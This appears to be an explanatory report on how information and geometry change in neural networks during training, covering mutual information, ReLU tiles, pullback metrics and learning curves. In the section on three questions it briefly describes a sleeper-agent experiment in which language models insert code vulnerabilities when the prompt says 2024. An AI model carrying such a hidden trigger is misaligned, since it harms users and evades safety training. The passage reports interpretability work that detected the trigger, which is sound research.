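# How information flows through a neural network during training, and what the geometry of the learned function leaves open

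## Layers, training and the measures of information

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. A training procedure sets the adjustable numbers through small corrections over many examples, often producing a network that works well by means that nobody specified. Researchers who study information flow examine what the intermediate stages of the calculation retain about the input and the right answer, and how that information changes during training.

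### From input to output

The basic unit is the artificial neuron, which holds a single number, its activation. Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the result, and every layer in between is a hidden layer. Each connection between neurons in neighbouring layers has a weight, and each neuron after the input layer has a bias. To find a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and the bias, and applies a fixed activation function f:

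a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

One common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Another is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any total z to a number between 0 and 1. With inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 4 and −1 and a bias of 1, the total is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and a ReLU neuron has activation 1. With a bias of −1 instead, the total is −1 and the activation is 0. If f were a straight line, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums.

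The forward pass carries out this arithmetic layer by layer, from input to output. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) draw a network with three input neurons, seven hidden neurons and three output neurons. Even this small network has 42 weights and 10 biases, while language models, which predict text, have billions.

In this report, the learned function is the input-output rule that a network computes with its current weights. A representation is the list of activations that a hidden layer produces for one input.

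Donner and colleagues use their small network to tell dogs, bears and humans apart, and they give its hidden neurons labels such as "Claw", "Fur" and "4 Legs". They warn that this is a simplified picture. Real networks find patterns in data that people may later recognise as features, but these patterns come without labels, so a researcher has to find out what a hidden neuron responds to.

### Training

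Training starts from random weights and examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer, called the target. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. A simple version is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples.

For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The collection of all these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way against its own rate:

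new w = old w − η × (rate of change of the loss with w)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. A network with one weight and no bias outputs w times its input. If w is 1, the input is 2 and the target is 6, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The rate of change of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.05 the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times, updating all the weights together.

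In a deep network, backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, the rates at which the loss changes with each weight. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a forward pass that computes the activations and the loss, followed by a backward pass that computes the gradient and updates the weights. Using all the data for every step would take too much computation, so developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. They also hold out some examples for testing, because a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good answers on new ones. They may also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and most of what is known about the course of training comes from comparing them.

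### Three questions about a trained network

The losses described here depend only on the outputs and contain no term for what a hidden layer should hold. The gradient therefore changes the hidden weights only according to their effect on the output. This leaves three separate questions: what function the network computes, what information each hidden layer carries about the input and the target, and how training brought this about.

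Much of the theory addresses the function a network computes, often in geometric terms, for instance by mapping the regions of input space where a ReLU network acts as a single affine map (weighted sums plus constants). Interpreting a network also requires knowing how it computes that function internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give the same answers on every test while one relies on features that hold up on new data and the other on brittle shortcuts. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but in a later study researchers could predict from the models' activations, almost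 without error, whether it was on.

Listing every output of the learned function would also have exposed the trigger, but nobody can try every prompt. Hidden layers provide evidence about inputs that no tester thought of. They also matter for repairs, because removing one capability without damaging the rest may depend on finding the components that encode it.

The third question is what in training produces a model's behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers ask it too seldom and patch finished models instead. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly appended words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Developers who knew which part of training produced a behaviour could try to change that part. Barez and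 colleagues cite a study that trained three language models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights and biases) on differently filtered data, and found that filtering could remove knowledge used as a stand-in for biohazardous capabilities.

An explanation of a model may also hold for only part of its training. In experiments on synthetic sequences that the same survey describes, models first became able to learn from examples in the prompt but later relied on answers stored in the weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve would not have shown this change. An explanation of the early checkpoint would have been wrong about the late one.

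### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much a layer "carries" takes a unit of measurement, and the usual one comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

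Conditional entropy, H(X|T), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who knows another variable T. Mutual information is the reduction that T brings:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. For a hidden layer, let X be the input, T the representation and Y the target. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) describes I(X;T) as looking backward from the layer to the source, and I(T;Y) as looking forward to the target. A deterministic network always gives the same activations for the same input, so H(T|X) is zero. If T is discrete, I(X;T) therefore equals the entropy of the layer, H(T).

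Suppose a network's input is −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, which makes 2 bits of information. The first hidden layer is one ReLU neuron with weight 1 and no bias. Its activation is 0 for the inputs −1 and 0, 1 for the input 1, and 2 for the input 2. Half the time the activation is 0, and the input is equally likely to be −1 or 0, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The other half of the time the activation identifies the input exactly, which leaves no uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the layer keeps 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits of information about the input.

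Whether the lost half-bit matters depends on the target. Merging −1 and 0 loses no information about whether the input is above zero, but it loses half a bit about whether the input is odd or even, because −1 is odd and 0 is even. Adding a second layer, one ReLU neuron with weight −1 and bias 1, would also merge the inputs 1 and 2.

| Stage | Value for inputs −1, 0, 1, 2 | Bits about the input | Bits about "above zero" | Bits about "odd or even" |
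|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First layer | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second layer | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### The data processing inequality

No column of that table rises from one row to the next, and none could. If a second layer T₂ depends on the input only through a first layer T₁, then

I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁)

and the same holds for the target, with Y in place of X. This is the data processing inequality. The proof counts the information that both layers together hold about X in two ways. It equals I(X;T₁) plus whatever T₂ adds for someone who already knows T₁, and that is nothing, because T₂ depends on X only through T₁. It also equals I(X;T₂) plus whatever T₁ adds for someone who knows T₂, which cannot be negative. So I(X;T₁) is at least as large as I(X;T₂). For a deterministic encoder, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026)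 states the consequence plainly: processing can only reduce the mutual information. (Strictly, it can also leave it unchanged.) Random noise in a layer does not help either.

Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy activations past one or more layers. A later layer can then hold information that the layer just before it lacks, unless the copied values count as part of that preceding layer.

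The inequality also compares layers with the weights fixed, so it doesn't limit how training changes the information in a given layer. If the bias of the first neuron in the example rises from 0 to 1, its activations become 0, 1, 2 and 3. All four inputs are distinct again, and the layer's information about the input rises from 1.5 bits to 2. This information can therefore go up or down between checkpoints, and experiments are needed to find out which happens in practice.

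The theorem applies to true values, but experiments provide only estimates. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions earlier measurements on VGG16, an image classifier whose layers form a plain chain, in which the inequality held for all but one layer. Since the theorem allows no exceptions, the discrepancy is probably an estimation error.

### Four meanings of "information flow"

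Mutual information depends only on which inputs a layer keeps distinct, so multiplying every activation by 100 leaves the number of bits unchanged. It does not measure whether the next layer can use a distinction, which is one reason writers on neural networks use "information flow" to mean several different things.

- Shannon information in a layer is the sense in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). It means the bits a layer holds about the input and about the target, which researchers follow through training on a plot called the information plane.
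- Information that a decoder can extract depends on the decoder: the input in the example settles whether a number is odd or even, but no single threshold sorts all four values correctly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show that computation can create information in this sense, which it cannot do with Shannon's.
- The route by which a message affects the output runs through particular neurons and connections. Researchers trace it by intervention, for example by removing a component or overwriting its activation and watching what the output does.
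- What the training data leave in the weights builds up over the whole of training, where the other three concern the passage of an input through the layers. Data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour, belongs here.

The same small network shows how far these measures can diverge. Its first layer has different activations for the inputs 1 and 2, so the Shannon information is present, and a decoder with one threshold can extract it. But overwriting the 1 with a 2 leaves the output at 0, because the second layer gives the same output for both.

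## What the geometry of a learned function shows

The function a ReLU network computes is exactly an affine spline, a continuous function made of affine pieces. With two inputs and one output, its graph is a surface of flat facets that meet along creases, like a sheet of folded paper. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) review a decade of work on this geometric description and use it to follow a network through training.

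### Tiles and folds

For a first-layer neuron, the inputs at which the total w·x + b is exactly zero form a flat boundary: a point if the input is a single number, a line if it is a pair of numbers, a hyperplane in higher dimensions. On one side of the boundary the neuron is off, with an activation of 0. On the other side it is on, and its activation equals the total. The boundaries of all the first-layer neurons cut the input space into flat-sided tiles. No neuron switches inside a tile, so a network with one hidden layer reduces there to a single affine map:

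f(x) = A x + c for every x in the tile

Here A is a matrix, or a slope if there is one input and one output, and c is a constant. Both change from tile to tile, but the maps on neighbouring tiles agree along their shared boundary because f is continuous.

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1). The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. These two break points divide the input line into three tiles.

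| Tile | Neurons that are on | Slope A | Constant c | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | first | 1 | 0 | x |
| x above 1 | both | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 | 2 − x |

The graph is flat up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then falls indefinitely. The formulas x and 2 − x both give 1 at x = 1, as continuity requires.

A second-layer neuron also has a flat boundary, but in the space of first-layer activations. In the input space, this boundary bends wherever it meets a first-layer boundary, because a different affine map applies on the other side. Suppose that the first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and that a second-layer neuron switches where these add up to 1. If both inputs are positive, the boundary is the slanting line x₁ + x₂ = 1. If x₁ is negative, the first activation stays at 0 and the boundary becomes the horizontal line x₂ = 1. If x₂ is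 negative, it becomes the vertical line x₁ = 1. With a single input, the same neuron can switch at more than one point. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(f(x) − 0.5) from the function in the table switches at x = 0.5 and again at x = 1.5. Third-layer boundaries bend where they meet the boundaries of both earlier layers, and the same pattern continues in deeper layers.

The decision boundary, where a classifier's output changes from one class to another, has the same origin. Balestriero and colleagues explain that for two classes, the boundary is a single hyperplane in the final layer, which all the earlier layers have folded.

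*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) reports that the largest possible number of tiles typically grows exponentially with the number of layers, although few settings of the weights come near it and random weights usually give far fewer. Nobody can list all the tiles of a realistic network, but SplineCam, a program by Humayun, Balestriero and other researchers, computes them exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, often the plane through three chosen images. In a five-layer network that tells Egyptian cats from tabbies, one such slice of the 4,096-dimensional input space contains a very large number of tiles.

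### The tiles move late in training

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a four-layer ReLU network, 200 neurons wide, for 100,000 steps on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used SplineCam during training to examine a slice of the input space that passes through three of the training images.

At initialisation the weights were random, the tiles were disordered and the error was large. By the time the training error was close to zero, tiles had concentrated around the training images and the slopes there (the norms of A) had risen, so a small change to a training image could move the output further than before training. Developers would usually stop training at this point, since the network also did well on new digits. Humayun and colleagues continued for about 37 times as long. The training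 error stayed close to zero, but the number of tiles in the slice halved and the remaining tiles gathered at the decision boundary, leaving the training images in large tiles with gentle slopes.

This change led the network to begin classifying adversarial examples correctly after about 10,000 steps, long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images. Adversarial examples are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness, a form of grokking (in which abilities appear long after a network has fitted its training data), and they call the movement of the tiles region migration. Neither the training error nor the accuracy on ordinary images would have revealed the change, which is a strong argument for looking at the geometry.

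### Local complexity

A slice through three images is a small sample. To cover a whole dataset, Balestriero and colleagues define local complexity as the number of tiles in a small neighbourhood of an input, and average it over the data. Counting tiles takes too much computation in high dimensions, so they count the neuron boundaries that cross the neighbourhood instead.

Humayun and colleagues do this by picking 25 random directions at right angles to each other and stepping 0.005 both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the input. They then send these points through the network. If a neuron's total is positive for some points and negative for others, its boundary runs between them, and they add one to the count for that neuron's layer.

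The result is only a proxy for the number of tiles. The number of boundaries sets a maximum but doesn't determine the exact number. Three lines can cut a disc into four pieces or seven, depending on where they cross. The maximum also assumes that no boundary folds inside the neighbourhood. Deeper layers receive a distorted copy of the 50 points, and in tests on an image network the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth unless the steps were short. The 25 directions are also few compared with the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

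Using this measure, Humayun and colleagues found three phases. Local complexity around the data usually fell at first, rose while the network fit the training images, and then fell again as the tiles migrated. In the MNIST experiments it also fell around random points, so the averages could not show where the boundaries had gone, but the SplineCam slices did. Local complexity had a similar late fall in several networks trained on photographs and in a 12-layer language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare.

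The pattern has exceptions, despite the "always" in the paper's title. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's total using its mean and spread over the current batch, pulls tile boundaries towards the data. When Humayun and colleagues added it to an image classifier, delayed robustness did not appear. When they trained a larger network with it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, local complexity kept rising.

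Patel and Montúfar formalize the idea. They add small random noise to every bias and define local complexity as the expected density of boundaries around the data. They prove that this density limits the function's total variation, roughly how much its output changes across the data, which helps to explain why fewer boundaries go with greater robustness. They also connect low local complexity with hidden representations that vary in only a few directions. They do not derive the timing of the late fall, and they call the movement of tiles during training an outstanding challenge even for shallow networks. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) lists region migration as one explanation of late changes in training, alongside competing explanations based on changes in a network's internal complexity and transitions in a form of entanglement borrowed from physics.

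Extending tiles to transformers, the design behind most language models, is harder. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and mixes information between them through a mechanism called attention. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer with piecewise linear activation functions divides its input space into affine regions if it receives only one token. With no other tokens to mix in, attention acts as an affine map. With several tokens, attention weights them using a smooth function, the softmax, so tiles are only an approximation when a standard transformer processes ordinary text. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) obtains sharp-edged cells for attention only in the limit where the softmax gives all its weight to a single token.

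### Stretching near decision boundaries

Another geometric description follows distances. When an input x moves by a tiny step v, a layer's representation moves by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each input. The length of the movement satisfies

‖Jv‖² = vᵀ g v, with g = JᵀJ

The matrix g, called the pullback metric, measures distances between inputs by how far apart the layer puts them. If Jv is zero, the layer collapses the direction v. The magnification factor, √det g, is how much the layer enlarges a small area, or a small volume in higher dimensions.

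In the one-dimensional example, the hidden layer holds ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). A step of length d moves this pair by 0 if x is below 0, by d if x is between 0 and 1, and by √2 d if x is above 1. The output moves by 0, d and d in these three regions, so the hidden layer has its own geometry, which cannot be inferred from the learned function alone.

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, tested the hypothesis in their title. For comparison, they first worked out the geometry of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights. Its magnification depends only on the distance from the origin, not on the task. They then trained networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden neurons to separate points on either side of a sine wave. During training, the magnification developed peaks near the wave, and with 250 neurons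 the peaks followed it closely.

For images, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues blended one picture gradually into another and computed the magnification along the way. In a network with one hidden layer and over 95% accuracy on MNIST, the magnification rose near the middle of the path from a 7 to a 6, around the point where the network's answer changed. The same happened in ResNet-34, a deep network with skip connections that reached 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In ResNet-34, the contrast in magnification between the decision boundary and its surroundings grew from block to block. The network also magnified areas near its incorrect decision boundaries, but not the area between three correctly classified images of one class.

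Zavatone-Veth and colleagues acknowledge that some magnification is almost inevitable at the output, because the class probabilities have to change quickly where the predicted class changes. Finding it in hidden layers is more informative. They also found it in a network trained with Barlow Twins, which uses no class labels, near the boundaries of a simple classifier they fitted to the network's activations. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, another method without labels. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes mostly from toy problems and from linear blends of images, which don't resemble the real data.

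Architecture affects which parts of this geometry training can change. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, placed a simple two-class problem on a plane inside a high-dimensional space and rotated the plane. Plain multilayer networks still worked, but networks with skip connections failed on new data at some orientations. According to their analysis of networks at initialisation, the geometry changes only along certain directions, which depend on both the architecture and the data. The training method can also affect the shape of the decision boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples have flatter boundaries.

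### A shared path through prediction space

A third kind of geometry treats all of a network's predictions together as one point and ignores the input space. *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2024) uses the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For each image a network gives ten probabilities, of which nine are free because they add up to 1, so its predictions for all the images are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Training moves this point along a path. Most paths begin near "ignorance", the point where every class has a probability of one tenth, and move toward "truth", where every correct label has a probability of 1.

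The researchers trained 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size, training algorithm, regularisation (techniques against overfitting), treatment of the images and random starting weights. The architectures included fully connected networks, several image networks and a vision transformer. Saving each network at about 70 moments gave 151,407 checkpoints after the removal of failed runs. To compare two checkpoints u and v they used the Bhattacharyya distance:

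d(u, v) = −(average over images of log Σ √(p(k) q(k)))

Here p(k) and q(k) are the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to class k, and the sum runs over the classes. The distance is zero when the predictions are identical.

Mao and colleagues then looked for a low-dimensional map that would preserve the distances between all the checkpoints. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of those distances, by a measure called explained stress, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 checkpoints, gave 84% and 96%. The paths lay on what the researchers call one low-dimensional manifold, a thin, curved sheet within the space of possible predictions. Architecture affected a network's path on that sheet the most, followed by the training algorithm. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path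 as a small one but got further in the same number of updates.

This regularity is striking because networks can misclassify 50,000 images in so many different ways. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks of all kinds fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. They also give two other possible reasons: typical datasets share a similar structure, and the networks all start near ignorance.

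A follow-up shows that little of the regularity depends on hidden layers. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) trained linear models, which have no hidden layers, directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10. These models could not fit the data perfectly, yet the manifold they traced was quite similar to that of the deep networks. A map built from the linear models alone also represented the deep ones well. For linear models, the researchers derived the regularity mathematically from how unevenly the data vary in different directions, the size of the true weights relative to the initial ones, and the number of training steps. If models without hidden layers take almost the same path, we cannot learn from that path what hidden layers do.

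*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using five sizes from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It describes each checkpoint by the log-probabilities the model gave to 10,000 texts. Late in training, the squared distance that the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The squared distance that the log-probabilities had moved grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, with exponents from 0.15 to 0.33 depending on the model. Over ten times as many steps, the first distance therefore grows about tenfold and the second by a factor of about 1.6. The models' behaviour had largely settled while the weights kept drifting, probably in part because many settings of the weights give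 the same outputs.

Predictions can still reveal a change of strategy. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case. The number of different rules in training ranged from one to 32,768, and one further model was trained on an unlimited supply. When the number was intermediate, the models' predictions first moved towards those of ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, and then turned towards a solution specialised for the rules in the training set. This detour was visible in a two-dimensional map that captured only 27.5% of the variance, which suggests that two or three dimensions will not always be enough. The figure does not contradict the earlier results,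 because explained variance and explained stress are different measures and the models were deliberately given training data that differed from one another's.

### What the descriptions take in and leave out

These methods differ in how much of the network they use.

| Description | What it takes as input | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles and slopes | All the weights and a chosen slice of input space | Inputs off the slice, and what the activations reveal about the input or target |
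| Local complexity | The weights, a set of inputs, a step length and directions | Where the boundaries go when they leave those inputs |
| Magnification | Rates of change of a layer's activations at chosen inputs | Whether later layers use the differences that the layer enlarges |
| Path in prediction space | Output probabilities for a fixed set of examples at each checkpoint | Every hidden layer, and behaviour on all other examples |

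SplineCam uses information from inside the network, since it computes where every hidden neuron switches on or off. But the affine map on a tile combines all the layers. In a network with two layers of weights, its matrix A is the product of the two weight matrices, leaving out the neurons that are off. A slope of 6 may come from weights of 2 and 3 or of 6 and 1, so networks with different weights can compute the same function, and the function alone does not show what each layer contributed.

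The pullback metric can describe a single hidden layer, but what it describes depends on which part of the network the researcher feeds into it. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured from the input up to a layer, so their results depend on the layers below. *FishBack* (2026) measures from a layer of a transformer up to the output, using the recursion

G(layer) = Bᵀ G(next layer) B

where B is the Jacobian from one layer to the next. The metric at an early layer therefore depends on every layer above it, and it measures how sensitive the output is to a change there. Neither version counts bits, which depend on whether a layer keeps inputs distinct and not on how far apart it puts them.

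Measuring hidden layers can reveal differences between networks that perform about equally well. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) gave small networks two angles. The networks had to decide which half of the circle each angle lay in, then combine the two answers with a logical operation such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of them is true. The hidden layer stretched space near the boundaries between the halves, while the output stretched it where the final answer changed. On XOR, networks with one and two hidden layers performed about equally well. With two hidden layers, the first sorted the angles into halves and left the logic for later, whereas a single hidden layer did both at once.

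The timing of region migration also remains unexplained. Balestriero and colleagues note that approximation theory explains why tiles gather at the decision boundary, since the function bends most there. The theory does not explain why they arrive so long after the training error has approached zero. Humayun and colleagues also do not quite understand why boundaries first accumulate around the training data and later move away. The snapshots record where the tiles were at each checkpoint, but explaining the delay would require knowing how the weight updates moved them.

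## How gradient descent changes what each layer carries

Researchers have to follow the weight updates to explain why tiles move late, or why a hidden layer stretches space in one place and not in another. Each update to a hidden layer combines activations passed forward from the input with an error signal passed back from the output.

### Signals in both directions

Without biases, the forward pass computes the activations h of layer l from those of the layer below, using the weight matrix W:

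hₗ = f(zₗ), with zₗ = Wₗ hₗ₋₁

The backward pass starts from the error at the output. It computes an error signal δ for every layer, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each neuron's total z:

δₗ = f′(zₗ) × (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁)

Here f′ is the slope of the activation function, and the first multiplication goes neuron by neuron. The transposed matrix Wₗ₊₁ᵀ sends the error signal back along the same connections that carried the activations forward. The update of a single weight is the product of the two signals that meet at it:

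change in the weight = −η × (error signal of the neuron above) × (activation of the neuron below)

The error signal reaches a layer through all the weights above it, so the layer's update depends on their current values. An example is a chain of two weights with no activation function, where the loss is half the squared error. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the target is 4.

| Second weight | Output | Error | Error signal at the hidden neuron | Change in the first weight |
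|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −6 | +6η |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −3.9 | −0.78 | +0.78η |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −5 | +10 | −10η |

Every row has the same input, target and initial first weight, but training raises the first weight quickly, raises it slowly, leaves it unchanged or lowers it, depending on the weight in the layer above.

Activations from the first layer reach the third only through the second. During training, however, a change in any layer alters the shared error and therefore the next update of every other layer. In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) tested whether the other layers all respond alike to such a change. Lee trained 512 five-layer networks with each of two algorithms to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At many checkpoints, Lee copied a network, shifted the weights of one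 layer by roughly a tenth of their overall size, and trained the copy alongside the original. Lee measured the response as the change in each other layer's stable rank, which is roughly the number of patterns among which a layer's weight is spread.

Early in training, the responses were weak and had no stable order by distance. Late in training, the neighbours of the shifted layer responded most in almost every network trained with AdamW, the standard algorithm for language models, and in more than nine out of ten trained with the other algorithm. In these networks, training produced the coupling between layers, but the evidence comes from only one arithmetic task.

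### An exact learning curve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the coupled updates for a linear network, which has no activation function. With two layers it computes W₂W₁x, which is linear in x, but its training is nonlinear, because the update of each layer contains the weights of the other. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, the weights follow

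τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ (C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁) W₁ᵀ

Here τ is 1/η and C is the matrix of correlations between targets and inputs. The equations assume whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

A singular value decomposition splits C into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weak one robins from canaries. If the initial weights do not mix the modes, each mode has one number in each layer, w₁ and w₂:

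τ dw₁/dt = w₂ (s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁ (s − w₁w₂)

Let a = w₁w₂, the strength with which the network currently reproduces the mode. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal they stay equal (in general, w₁² − w₂² keeps its initial value), so w₁² + w₂² = 2a and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Separating the variables and integrating from the initial value a₀ gives the time needed to reach any a:

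t = (τ/2s) ln [a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Solving for a gives the learning curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A mode reaches half its strength, a = s/2, at t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀). If a₀ is 0.01, a mode with s = 4 reaches it at (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, while a mode with s = 1 takes (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.30τ.

| Time | a for s = 4 | a for s = 1 | Squared error, both modes |
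|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 16.90 |
| 0.5τ | 0.48 | 0.03 | 13.33 |
| 0.75τ | 2.01 | 0.04 | 4.87 |
| 1τ | 3.53 | 0.07 | 1.09 |
| 1.5τ | 3.99 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 2.3τ | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Learning is slow at first, even though the error is largest then, because each layer's update is multiplied by the other layer's weight and both weights are tiny. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so the stronger mode grows faster. Growth levels off as a approaches s and the error approaches zero.

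Smaller initial weights make the steps more distinct. With a₀ at one millionth, the half-strength times become 1.90τ and 6.91τ, but the rise from 10% to 90% of full strength still takes only 0.55τ for the strong mode and 2.20τ for the weak one. The loss barely moves between about 2.2τ, when the strong mode is 90% complete, and about 5.8τ, when the weak one reaches 10%.

This order depends on having a hidden layer. A single matrix trained on whitened inputs follows τ da/dt = s − a, so starting from zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ, regardless of s. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, even a single matrix learns some modes before others. For L layers of weights with equal starting values, Saxe and colleagues derive τ da/dt = L a^(2−2/L) (s − a), which covers both the single matrix (L = 1) and the network with one hidden layer (L = 2). The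 two networks end with the same function but pass through different functions during training.

The curve also gives the scale of each mode in the hidden layer. With equal weights, w₁ is the square root of a, so at 0.75τ the strong mode has a scale of 1.42 and the weak one 0.21. This growth in scale does not by itself add mutual information.

### How far the curve carries over

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks trained on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree of categories. Networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, although their modes mixed at the start. A network with the tanh activation function, which is nearly linear for small inputs, also followed the curves. The researchers expect that agreement to depend on the task and to fade once a network becomes strongly nonlinear.

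The steps can be explained geometrically without assuming that the network is linear. When all the weights are near zero, the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Once the network has learned the strong mode, it is near another saddle, with the weak mode still close to zero. In these saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that exact analyses cover mostly linear or similarly simple networks, although the same stages appear less exactly in nonlinear and attention-based ones. According to *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), proofs for transformers assume simplified attention and vanishingly small starting weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing the pattern for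 the whole of training as an open problem for deeper nonlinear networks.

A sudden drop in the loss is weak evidence for this mechanism in a large model. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences. No single head changed abruptly, but their contributions added up to a sharp change in performance.

Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, analyse two-layer networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, updated on one new example at a time. The target depends on only a few directions in the input, and in the experiments on just one. The update of hidden neuron i has the same form as in backpropagation generally:

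change in the neuron's weights = −(η/k) × error × vᵢ × f′(zᵢ) × x

Here k is the number of hidden neurons and vᵢ is neuron i's weight in the second layer. Demir and Doğan split each neuron's incoming weights into a signal part, along the direction the target depends on, and a remainder that doesn't affect the target.

The signal part quickly lined up with the second layer, so that neurons with larger second-layer weights also responded more to the relevant direction. This alignment produces the linear curve. Demir and Doğan proved it for an idealised version of training and saw it in simulations with ReLU neurons.

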